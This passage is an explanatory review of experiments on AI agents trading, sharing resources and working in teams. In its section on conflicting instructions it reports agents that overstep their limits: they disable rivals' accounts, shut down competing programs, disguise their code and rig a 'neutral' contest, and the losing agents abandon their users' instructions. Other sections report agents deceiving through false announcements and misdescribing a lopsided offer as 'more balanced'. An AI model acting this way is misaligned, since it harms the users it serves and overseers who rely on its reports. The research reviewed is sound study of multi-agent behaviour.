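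Capability mostly determined the combined profit. Flagship models captured 98.9% of the largest possible total, and the cheapest tier captured 91.0%. The flagships took more rounds (3.25 against 2.75), apparently because they kept exploring offers while the cheaper models settled for a rough first one. If delay reduces the surplus, those extra rounds offset some of the flagships' advantage. Across all models, negotiations took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and Liang and Xu estimate that the delay could destroy 21–34% of the possible surplus.

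Capability was a much poorer guide to who got the larger share. Among models from the same company, the stronger one tended to get more. When Liang and Xu replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini, against the same GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model is highly capable, but kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got 70% on average with Qwen, 50% with Google's Gemini and 40% with OpenAI's models. Qwen seems to be a strong agent that concedes readily as a seller, which leaves its principal with less of the surplus.

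An agent earns a share of the total surplus, so a weak agent can gain or lose when it meets a stronger one. Suppose the best possible contract is worth $1,000, and two cheap agents reach 91.0% of that and split it evenly, for $455 each. One side then upgrades, and we generously assume that this alone raises the total to 98.9%. The other side gains if it keeps more than 46% of the surplus. Liang and Xu found that swapping which of two models from the same company was the seller shifted the split by roughly 17 percentage points. If the weaker side's share falls by half that amount from an even split, it keeps 41.5%, or $410, which is $45 less than before even though the total has grown by $79.

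If the weaker side upgrades too, the two sides split the total evenly again and get about $494 each. Both are better off than at the start, as long as the upgrade costs less than $39. But when the agents are only haggling over the price of flour they would have traded anyway, the total can't grow. Each principal still has a reason to buy a stronger agent, and if both do, they pay more for the same split.

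A principal may be able to change its share without changing models. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the strongest influence on the division was how patient each agent's prompt told it to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation that their design could explain. Liang and Xu gave the agents a numerical discount factor, which is how much a dollar is worth if it comes a round later, and both sides knew it. Instructions hardly mattered in Project Deal, but a request to "negotiate hard" gives an agent much less to work with than a discount factor does.

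### Whether worse terms are exploitation

A Haiku user who paid $2.45 more for a lamp than an Opus user would have paid may still be glad to have it. If the price was within the buyer's limit, both sides gained. The seller's agent was also doing its job, and the seller could fairly have complained if it had bargained less hard because the buyer's agent was weaker.

But "better than no deal" is a very low standard, since even a price of $35.99 for the bakery's flour would meet it. It is more useful to compare the result with what the same buyer would have got through an equally capable agent, and by that standard the Haiku user lost $2.45. Exploitation, as the word is used here, also requires that the other agent gained by using the weakness. Prices alone can't establish this, because a seller that starts high and comes down slowly with everybody will get more from a buyer that gives in quickly.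 It would be exploitation if the seller recognised a weak model and raised its opening price for that reason. An experimenter could test for this by telling the seller's agent which model it is about to face and seeing whether its first offer changes.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports a negotiation in which GPT-5.1 described its counteroffer as "more balanced" although it raised GPT-5.1's own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and the two reached a fairer deal. An agent too weak to do the arithmetic might have accepted, and that would be exploitation even though it would still have received 6.7% of the gains.

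In Liang and Xu's experiment, the cheapest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagships. These deals can't be defended on the ground that both sides gain. But a seller that can't see the buyer's demand can't tell from the buyer's acceptance that the buyer will lose money, so the seller's profit may be luck rather than exploitation. Who should cover the loss is a question for contract and liability law.

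### Why the losses go unnoticed

Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.345).

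That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 28 people, 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant, so a moderate preference could have gone undetected. The fairness ratings are more convincing because they were nearly identical even though the prices differed.

It isn't surprising that people missed the difference. The ruby's owner saw a $35 offer on a $40 listing, which looks like an ordinary sale. Only someone who could see the other market would know that the ruby could have fetched $65. Outside an experiment there is no other market to look at, and users would be slow to notice the difference from experience. Suppose the prices of a user's purchases vary with a standard deviation of $10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $2.45 difference between two agents, the user would need about 260 purchases with each, which would take ten years for a bakery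 that buys once a week.

Users who don't know that their agent is overpaying won't complain or switch, so the seller doesn't face the usual pressure to improve a bad product. Switching to a stronger agent might be inexpensive. At the prices listed earlier for Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, a negotiation in which the agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 5,000 costs 60 cents with Fable and less than a cent with Haiku. If the stronger model saved $2.45, as Opus did, the saving would be about four times what the model cost to run. Many users would presumably switch if they saw those figures, but they see only the bill for the agent, which makes the weaker one look like a bargain.

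Roggio, writing in the trade publication Practical Ecommerce, notes that small disadvantages could compound over thousands of transactions, as when a merchant's procurement agent slightly overpays suppliers every time. Overpaying by $2.45 per purchase would add up to $2,450 over a thousand purchases. The marketplace operator could spot this quickly because it sees everyone's deals, but if it earns a commission on each sale, it has little reason to disclose it. Economists have studied markets in which unwary buyers fund sophisticated buyers' good deals, and those markets can be quite stable.

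### Limiting what agents know about each other

If strong agents profit from knowing a weak agent's limit, a marketplace could try to hide that limit. Erdogan and colleagues tested how much agents should know about each other, using ten models, three kinds of market and three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, each agent knew only its own values. At the middle level, it also got a rough hint, such as which goods the other side preferred or whether a profitable deal existed. At the highest level, it knew the other side's exact values.

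Exact knowledge greatly helped whichever side could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. When GPT-5.1 was the seller and made the only offer, it took 68.8% of the surplus with the rough hint and 97.3% with the exact figures. At the higher share, the bakery would pay about $35.57 for flour worth $36. When the buyer made the only offer, the seller's share fell from 27.4% with the rough hint to 0.4% with the exact figures.

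Allowing more counteroffers protected the weaker position even when both limits were known, though not for every model. With up to six messages instead of two, GPT-5.1 sellers got 74.5% of the surplus when they moved first and 32.6% when they moved second. Grok 4.7 sellers still got 98.7% when they moved first.

In a second market, two agents swapped goods that they valued differently, so some trades were better than others. The table shows what share of the largest possible combined gain each pair of identical models achieved.

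| Model | Rough hint | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The two models that found nearly the best trades from a hint did worse with exact values, because they used them to demand more for themselves. In markets where the second agent had more room to do this, exact values raised a GPT-6 Sol agent's gain by 11.1 points and cut its partner's by 22.5. About half of the partner's loss therefore went to the GPT-6 Sol agent, and the rest went to neither agent. The two models that had been missing good trades needed exact values to find them. Hiding these values would protect such agents from a greedy partner but would also leave them with less to share.

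The case for hiding exact values is strongest in auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. With exact values, sellers asked for more and, for most models, buyers offered less. If the bakery bids $24 and the wholesaler asks $32, there is no sale and the $16 gain is lost. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains with the rough hint and 64.1% with exact values.

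Erdogan and colleagues also paired different models, using GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3. In auctions, all six pairings did better with the rough hint, by 4.9 to 14.6 points. In the swapping market, the effect depended on the pair. Exact values lowered the score of GPT-5.1 and Gemini by 9.6 points when one side had more room to extract gains, but raised the score of Sonnet and Grok by 10.8 to 23.8 points. In one-item bargaining, exact values helped every pair when the surplus was small, presumably because a deal was easy to miss. When the surplus was large, they hurt every pair that included GPT-5.1. These figures score each pair as a whole and average over which model played which role, so they are better evidence about combined results than about how the weaker model did.

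How far a marketplace should limit disclosure depends on what is being traded. For a single good, such as a sack of flour, a hint that a deal is possible may be enough. When agents had ten kinds of goods to swap, exact values improved the outcome for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to the tenth. One way to get the benefit of exact values without encouraging greed is to give them only to a mediator, which proposes the trade with the largest combined gain and leaves each side free to refuse. In Erdogan and colleagues' test, this achieved nearly the best possible total gain, in markets where agents that negotiated directly did better with less information.

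A marketplace can withhold the bakery's price limit from the wholesaler, but the bakery's own weak agent may still reveal it. *Agent-Native Applications* suggests checking each outgoing message against rules about what the recipient may know, with looser rules for a trusted partner than for a new supplier. This check would catch a stated price limit more easily than a remark about how little flour is left.

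Hiding the other side's limit does not help an agent that ignores its own. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining games, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing offer in 8.9% of negotiations when it knew only its own value, in 5.6% with the rough hint, and never with exact values. Secrecy may therefore make this mistake more common. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for the cheapest models. For the bakery, this could be one line of ordinary code that blocks any payment above $36 a sack. It would stop the worst deals but still allow a price of $35.99.

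## Public goods and shared resources in mixed groups

When several agents share a resource, such as a stock database or a loading bay, one agent's work can benefit all the others, and one agent's overuse can harm them all. Which agents lose out depends on what they share and which of them cooperate.

### The river and the orchard

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two games in which five agents move around a grid and eat apples. In the river game, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. An agent scores a point for each apple it eats and nothing for cleaning, and each apple goes to whoever reaches it first, so cleaning is a contribution to a public good. Agents must find out by trial which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. In the orchard game, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples still hang nearby, and a patch eaten bare stays bare,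 so agents cooperate by leaving some apples on the trees.

The agents can't talk to each other or see each other's scores. They play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map and carry short notes from one trial to the next.

Guo and colleagues first tested eight models in uniform teams, and Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games. In the orchard, its agents averaged 13.5 points each, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the other six models. They scored higher partly because they showed more restraint, which made their orchards last much longer than the others, although no team kept its orchard alive for a whole trial. They also waited for apples to ripen, eating 72% of them at the most valuable stage, compared with 35–52% for the other models. GPT-6 Sol had learned as much as Opus about which apples were worth most, but its agents often ate them too early.

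In the river game, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on, for nearly every model. In one team of five GPT-6 Luna agents, one ate 39 apples in a trial without cleaning anything, while another cleared 49 cells of waste and ate none. All five were copies of the same model, so the burden can be very uneven even among equally strong agents.

In the mixed "arena", Guo and colleagues put one agent each from Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and three cheaper models (GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) into the same game. Opus kept cleaning the river and did a growing share of the work, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any uniform team except the all-Opus one. But Opus earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. Opus kept cleaning even though it had noticed the free-riding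 and written in its notes about one of the others, "D never cleans."

In the orchard, the mixed team stripped the trees as fast as uniform teams of the other four models did, and Opus's return fell to about the level of those teams. Opus still picked apples at their best stage but no longer left any to regrow. One Opus agent wrote, "Apples held back mostly go to others." Another tried to stop the greediest agent by zapping it, which freezes the target for 12 steps, but noted that this hadn't worked.

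The arena results come from only three episodes per game, each with a single Opus agent. The direction of the effects is believable because Opus agents in different episodes wrote down the same reasons for their actions. The sizes of the effects could easily change with more runs. Every agent was also told that only its own apples counted, so Opus's principal could complain that its agent had spent much of its time working for competitors.

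### Why one cleaner can be enough

To measure the incentives, Guo and colleagues ran teams of GPT-6 Luna agents and told some to care about the whole group and the rest to care only about themselves. In the river game, a lone cooperator among four selfish agents earned more than a selfish agent in a team with no cooperators. There are hardly any apples if nobody cleans the river, so an agent that expects no help does best to clean it itself, just as the large pig does best to press the lever. In the orchard, a selfish agent earned more than a cooperative one no matter how many of the others cooperated.

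The difference is whether other agents can undo a contribution. When Opus clears a stretch of river, the others can eat the apples that grow as a result, but they can't put the waste back. When Opus leaves an apple hanging, anyone can eat it. Suppose a patch has 20 apples, each of the five agents would normally eat four, and the patch regrows only if at least four apples remain. If one agent spares its four and the others eat one more each, the patch still dies, and the agent that held back has given up four apples without saving it.

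The river is therefore close to a total-effort task. The orchard is closer to a weakest-link task, because the greediest agent determines the result and skill at picking apples doesn't help an agent protect them.

Opus may still have cleaned more than its own interest required. A lone cleaner does better than it would in a team where nobody cleans, but Opus had some help in the arena. In one episode, it noted three other agents removing or lightening waste. It might have earned more by cleaning a little less and leaving the rest to them, but this is risky. In GPT-6 Sol's uniform teams, total cleaning and returns both fell as agents came to rely on one another to clean.

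### A cooperative weak agent among stronger ones

In the river example, the burden fell on the strong agent. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, found a case where it falls on the weak agent. They had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each, and repeated every combination 20 times. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a non-binding public announcement of what it would do, and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick, which costs a small fraction of what the other two cost.

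In the *diner's dilemma*, five diners agree to split the bill equally. The expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10 to the person eating it, and the cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5. Each diner nets $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gets $5 more enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more, because the other four pay the remaining $4.80 of the extra cost. Switching therefore gains the diner $3.80, whatever the others order.

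The table shows average earnings per round. In the mixed groups, the odd one out announced first.

| Group | Each Llama earned | Each other agent earned |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llamas | $2.99 | – |
| Five GPTs, or five Claudes | – | $2.00 |
| One Llama, four GPTs | $0.82 | $2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claudes | $0.02 | $2.62 |
| One GPT, four Llamas | $2.60 | $4.15 |
| One Claude, four Llamas | $1.95 | $5.99 |

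A group of Llamas does better than a group of either stronger model, because Llamas almost always order the cheap option. In mixed groups, the same habit means that a single Llama among stronger models does badly, while a single Claude among Llamas does well.

Shi and colleagues infer that Llama treats other agents' announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as *cheap talk*, meaning non-binding statements that don't directly affect payoffs. On this account, the GPTs announce that they will order something cheap, Llama responds by ordering something cheap, and the GPTs then order something expensive. Llama did even worse among GPTs when it announced last ($0.23), so hearing their announcements first did not protect it.

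The details of the results fit this explanation poorly. If the four stronger agents always ordered expensive, the earnings in the table imply that Llama ordered cheap in about 31% of rounds with GPTs and 52% with Claudes. The GPTs announced something other than what they planned 79% of the time, but the Claudes did so only 14% of the time. If false promises were the cause, Llama should have ordered cheap more often with the GPTs, and it did the opposite. In the all-Llama groups, the agents usually announced expensive and then ordered cheap, so each of them heard the others promise to be selfish and cooperated anyway. A general habit of ordering cheap, which Llama partly drops in bad company, would explain this at least as well. (Neither explanation predicts what happened when two Llamas joined three GPTs. The Llamas earned $4.38 and the GPTs $1.53.)

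The two explanations call for different remedies. If Llama misunderstands announcements, a platform could make them binding or explain them to every agent. If Llama just tends to order the cheap option, a rule about announcements won't help, and its principal should change the instructions or use another model.

### When the gap nearly vanishes

Shi and colleagues found much smaller gaps in other games between the one agent that differed and the rest. The largest gap was $0.45 in the public goods game, where agents typically earned a little over $5, and $0.38 in a weakest-link game. They conclude that big gaps arise mainly where an agent that cooperates directly gives money to those that don't, as when agents split a bill.

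But the gap in earnings between agents can be small because all of them lose a lot. In the weakest-link game, five Claudes earned $5.00 each, the most possible. When a GPT replaced one of them, the GPT earned $3.79 and the four Claudes earned $3.84 each. When a Llama replaced one instead, it earned $3.87 and the Claudes earned $3.71 each.

A large gap in earnings can also arise without the weaker agents losing anything. In the *El Farol bar* game, an agent that goes to the bar gets $10 if fewer than half the group go and loses $5 otherwise, while an agent that stays at home gets nothing. One Claude among four Llamas earned $7.40 a round and the Llamas earned $0.04. This gap does not show exploitation, because five Llamas on their own earn only $0.01. They nearly always stay at home, so Claude took a place that would otherwise have gone unused. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in this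 game as minimal, although some in their full results exceed $8.

To find out who loses from being in a mixed group, it is better to compare an agent's earnings with what it would have earned with different partners than with what its partners earned. By that measure, Opus 5.5 lost in the river scenario and Llama lost in the dinner scenario, while Claude's Llama partners lost nothing in the bar scenario.

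### Whether stronger models cooperate more

Opus 5.5 was the strongest model in its group and Llama was the weakest in its own, so these experiments don't show whether strength and willingness to cooperate go together. The best-known evidence that they don't is *Corrupted by Reasoning*, which tested uniform groups of seven agents in a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and could contribute to a pot that grew by a factor of 1.6. It also chose between a group without sanctions and one in which members got 20 more tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. Spending one token on a reward gave the recipient one token, while spending one on a punishment took three from its target. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

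| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of free-riders | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

Free-riders here are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer. Llama and GPT-4o answer without extended reasoning, and they chose the group with sanctions at least 97% of the time. The o-series models reason step by step before answering. One of them, o1-mini, chose that group only 28% of the time, and its agents often wrote that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff.

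With more reasoning, o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, which complicates the claim in the paper's title that reasoning is to blame. The 12.6 figure comes from a single run. The agents with the most reasoning still earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed, probably because they punished each other so much. They gave out almost as many punishments as rewards, and each punishment destroys four tokens in total, while a reward only moves one token from one agent to another. Human players in a similar experiment punished even more, at 1.66 punishments per reward, yet ended up cooperating almost fully.

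*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) added costly punishment to a four-player public goods game. Punishment raises people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but it produced no gain among language models of any size tested. This may be because the models punished the wrong agents.

All the models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* date from early 2025 or before. A newer comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), found that models play competitive games similarly but differ 48-fold in how often they cooperate. Four frontier models from Anthropic cooperated 69.0% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5% to 6.3% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Which company trained a model explained more of the variation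 than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability, which fits Yadav and colleagues' results.

Reasoning may still change how a model cooperates. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and found that these reasoning models generally gave more weight to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models. In a "harmony game", where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does, the reasoning models cooperated every time and the non-reasoning ones did not. Reasoning therefore seems to make agents follow incentives more closely. If so, a reasoning model would tend to cooperate with a weak agent that cooperates only as long as its partner does, and to free-ride on a weak agent that always cooperates.

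Mixing models may also reduce cooperation. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found that pairs of models cooperate more, including in a public goods game, when their internal representations are more alike. But similar agents also make the same mistakes at the same time. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth, and they all tried to get their jobs through by checking the system up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

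### Scarce resources

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied when this kind of overload happens. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource, such as a charging station, with room for between one and six agents. Most of the agents used very small language models to predict demand from recent rounds. Johnson compared five kinds of population, ranging from identical agents to agents that had different models, could learn and could form groups.

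When the shared resource had room for less than about half the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least. When it had room for more than about 60% of them, the most sophisticated populations almost never overloaded it. Johnson therefore advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run identical cheap software in the cars, but to use diverse models that learn if it has five stations.

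However, the simple agents had a large advantage. Each tried to use the resource with a fixed probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents, which was 2/7 for two stations and seven cars. Someone who knew both numbers had to set that probability. Even then, more than two cars would turn up about 32% of the time. The result is therefore better evidence that a good fixed rule can beat learning under scarcity than that unintelligent agents coordinate well. But Johnson also reports that more capable models did worse in a similar test of larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

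When the resource had room for only one agent, it was overloaded 91.5% of the time, yet some of the agents that followed their model's predictions won 84.2% of rounds. In Johnson's scoring, an agent also wins by staying away when the resource is overloaded, and at least about nine in ten of these agents' wins must have come this way. The losing agents were those that kept showing up. Johnson did not mix simple and sophisticated agents in one population, so it is an open question which of them would keep trying to use an overloaded resource.

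### Unequal power

In a real system, the strong agent may also have more control over the shared resource, for example because it acts faster or has wider permissions. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested the effect of this control alone by giving it to one of four agents running on the same model.

The four agents shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each could take up to $30 a round, and whatever they left doubled, up to a maximum of $120. The pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. In one version, all the agents chose at the same time. In others, one agent chose last after seeing what the rest had taken. This agent was either a "boss", who had the same $30 limit as everyone else, or a "king", who could take everything that was left. In the harshest version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

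An agent's payoff in each round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained. If a king takes an extra $60, it gains $20 but loses $15 from its share of the remainder, so it is only $5 better off. The other three agents lose $15 each, which leaves the group $40 worse off overall, even before counting the damage to later rounds.

Many kings did this anyway. Across 11 models, with five runs of each version, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king that could lie. The more the powerful agent took, the sooner the pool collapsed (r = −0.86).

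More capable models did not reliably keep the pool from collapsing. GPT-5's pool lasted in every run with a boss and in none with a king, while the older GPT-4o's lasted in every run with either. Ignorance was not the main problem either. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered all 50 questions about how much an agent could take without depleting the pool, but as king it took 96% of what was left, and the pool collapsed in the first round. This is defection rather than failure, so teaching the agent more about sustainable use is unlikely to fix it.

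### Conflicting instructions

Agents can also fight over a resource because their principals want incompatible things. In August 2026, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran this 120 times for each of several Claude models, and each run lasted up to four hours.

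With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their code as somebody else's. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or never ended. With Mythos 5, a much stronger model, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

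This is good evidence that a stronger model can be better at making peace, but Mythos-class agents often locked out their rivals first and negotiated afterwards. Anthropic concludes that capability and willingness to cooperate are separate, and that more capable models can use force more quickly. Since all three agents in each run were equally strong, none had a lasting advantage. If Mythos 5 shared the server with two weaker agents, it could presumably lock them out before they understood what was happening. Whether it then let them back in would depend on its disposition.

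Even with a truce, only one of the three users could get the program in the language they had asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents chose between the three versions with a speed contest. One agent, working in Rust, looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the losing agents gave up on their users' instructions, although those two users had never agreed to a contest.

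### Which side pays

The river, the restaurant bill, the orchard and the weakest-link game differ in how far one agent can help or harm the rest. Together with who is willing to cooperate, this largely decides where the loss falls:

| What the agents share | Only the strong agent cooperates | Only the weak agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit that one agent can produce (river) | The strong agent pays and the weak ones gain | The weak agent pays if it can do the job, and otherwise everyone loses |
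| A cost that each can shift to the others (bill) | The strong agent pays and the weak ones gain | The weak agent pays and the strong ones gain |
| A stock that anyone can take from (orchard) | The strong agent loses its advantage and the stock runs out | The stock runs out, and the weak agent gets least if it keeps holding back |
| A result set by the lowest effort (weakest link) | Everyone loses about equally | Everyone loses about equally |

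The experiments directly support the entries for a cooperative strong agent at the river and in the orchard, for a cooperative weak agent splitting a bill, and for Claude agents whose weaker partner holds back effort. The other entries follow from the payoffs, but none of these studies tested them with a strong and a weak model.

Capability mostly affects the size of the loss. A weak agent that can't work out which tools clean the river can't keep it clean for four free-riders, however willing it is, while Opus could. Power also matters, because a king can empty the pool whether or not its subjects hold back. Weak agents can therefore lose heavily even when they don't cooperate.

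The main gap in this evidence is that no experiment varied the agents' capability while keeping their willingness to cooperate the same. Guo and colleagues already have most of what they need to run one. They could rerun the arena with Opus under the selfish instructions they gave to some of the Luna agents, and a cheaper model under the cooperative ones. If the cheaper model then did most of the cleaning and earned the least, that would show that the burden falls on the agents more willing to cooperate. If the river stayed dirty, that would show that some public goods need a strong agent to maintain them.

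## Teams that combine strong and weak models

When all the agents in a team work for one principal, none of them gains by free-riding, and a weak agent does harm mainly by making mistakes. Suppose a bakery asks one strong agent and three weak ones how much flour it will need next month. If only the strong agent gets it right, the other three must defer to it for the bakery to benefit.

### How teams dilute expertise

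*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of models can match its best member. Each team had four models, none with a special role. The models answered a question separately, discussed it for four rounds, and then answered again. The majority's answer counted as the team's.

One set of tests used 100 problems from each of five standard benchmarks and teams whose members differed greatly in ability. The team for Humanity's Last Exam, for example, consisted of GPT-5, which got 29% right on its own, and three models that got 12.5% to 15%. In some runs, the experimenters told the team which member was the expert on each problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

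| Benchmark | Average member | Best member | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 77.3 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.3 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.6 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

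The last column shows how often a team would be right if it always followed a member with the correct answer. Teams that did not know which member was the expert fell short of this upper bound by 6.3% on MMLU Pro to 41.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, where they scored 28.0 against 47.5. Teams that knew the expert fell 3.7% to 24.2% short and beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks. The abstract by Pappu and colleagues says that teams lose up to 41.1% even when they know who the expert is, but that figure comes from a team that did not know. No real team would get this help, because the experimenters needed the correct answers to choose the expert.

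Without the help, the team scored within two points of its best member on four benchmarks, a gap small enough to be chance. On MATH-500 it scored 10.5 points lower than its best member. If each of the team's four models had belonged to a different principal, the principal with the strongest model would have lost those 10.5 points by joining the team, and the principal with the weakest would have gained 29.5.

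Three ranking tasks give better evidence that teams neglect an expert they know about. The tasks used two small older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. In one, the team has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. One agent gets NASA's reasoning about each item. The team's error is the total number of places by which the 15 items are out of position. The other tasks concern a fire on a yacht and an election for student president.

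| Task | One expert alone | Team of four experts | One expert, named | One expert, not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 14.8 | 16.2 | 25.4 | 25.1 |
| Yacht | 20.0 | 19.1 | 30.6 | 31.8 |
| Election | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 6.1 |

Pappu and colleagues split a team's shortfall relative to its expert into two parts. The first comes from not knowing who the expert is, and they measure it by naming the expert and seeing how much the error falls. The second comes from not deferring to the expert, and is the gap that remains after the expert is named. In the yacht task, naming the expert reduced the error by 1.2 places and left a gap of 10.6. It didn't help at all in the Moon task, and it helped most in the election task, where it closed nearly half the gap. Four experts together did about as well as one, so discussion alone doesn't explain the shortfall. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier studies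 in which human teams usually matched their expert once they knew who it was.

The transcripts suggest why the teams of models fell short of their experts. In one Moon discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list, because the team would be on the sunlit side and spacesuits control temperature anyway. Another agent acknowledged the argument but still proposed moving the heater up to 8th place as a compromise. The more often non-experts proposed such compromises, the further the team fell short of its expert (r = 0.55 in the Moon task and 0.69 in the election task). Teams did better when non-experts deferred to the expert. The yacht task showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

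These are only correlations, but changing the instructions had the effect we would expect if compromise were the cause. An automatic optimiser rewrote the Moon instructions until they were close to an order to copy the expert. The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. If the agents are just going to copy the expert, the bakery could ask the strong agent alone and avoid paying for the other three.

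Teams of eight underperformed their expert by more than teams of four or two did. If members average their views, an expert has half the influence in a team of two and an eighth in a team of eight.

Averaging helps when the member who disagrees is a saboteur. Suppose three members place an item 5th, the fourth places it 13th, and they settle on the average, 7th. The team is six places out if the fourth member is an expert and 13th is right, but only two places out if the fourth is a saboteur and 5th is right. Pappu and colleagues found that teams did barely worse when one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the others. They ran each version only three times, and none of these teams had an expert, so it is still a hypothesis that averaging explains both results.

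### Which teams contain a mistake

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on faulty team members in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They compared six existing systems that used three different structures. They made one agent in each team faulty without the other agents knowing, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting mistakes into its messages.

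| Structure | Who talks to whom | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | One agent stands above others that also talk to each other | 5.5% |

The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the sizes of these losses are now mostly of historical interest. The order was the same for both models and both ways of introducing faults. Performance fell most in coding, by 22.6%, and least in translation, by 4.7%, because one wrong line can break a program but rarely ruins a translation.

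Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did well because the agent at the top saw several versions of the answer. If so, the advantage comes from having more than one version, which a hierarchy doesn't always provide. In one of their hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, so the judge had another answer to choose from, whereas in the linear systems the faulty agent was the only programmer.

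Later work supports this reading. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested communication faults, such as messages that never arrive, and found a different ranking of team structures. Linear and hierarchical teams both lost about 97% of the successes they had when communication worked, while flat teams lost 37–62%. In flat teams, the evidence had a second, direct route to the agent that needed it, and the advantage mostly disappeared when a fault struck before the evidence reached that route. *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams with more agents and more links between them generally withstood faults better.

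This result doesn't necessarily contradict Pappu and colleagues' finding that larger teams do worse, because the two experiments measured different things. Extra members help when any one of them might be wrong, but they get in the way when one member knows much more than the rest.

Huang and colleagues also tried two repairs. One had every agent challenge what it received, and the other added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. Together, the repairs recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems tested. The principal then pays for checks on sound agents as well as on the faulty one, because nobody knows in advance which agent is faulty.

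### The price of tolerating faults

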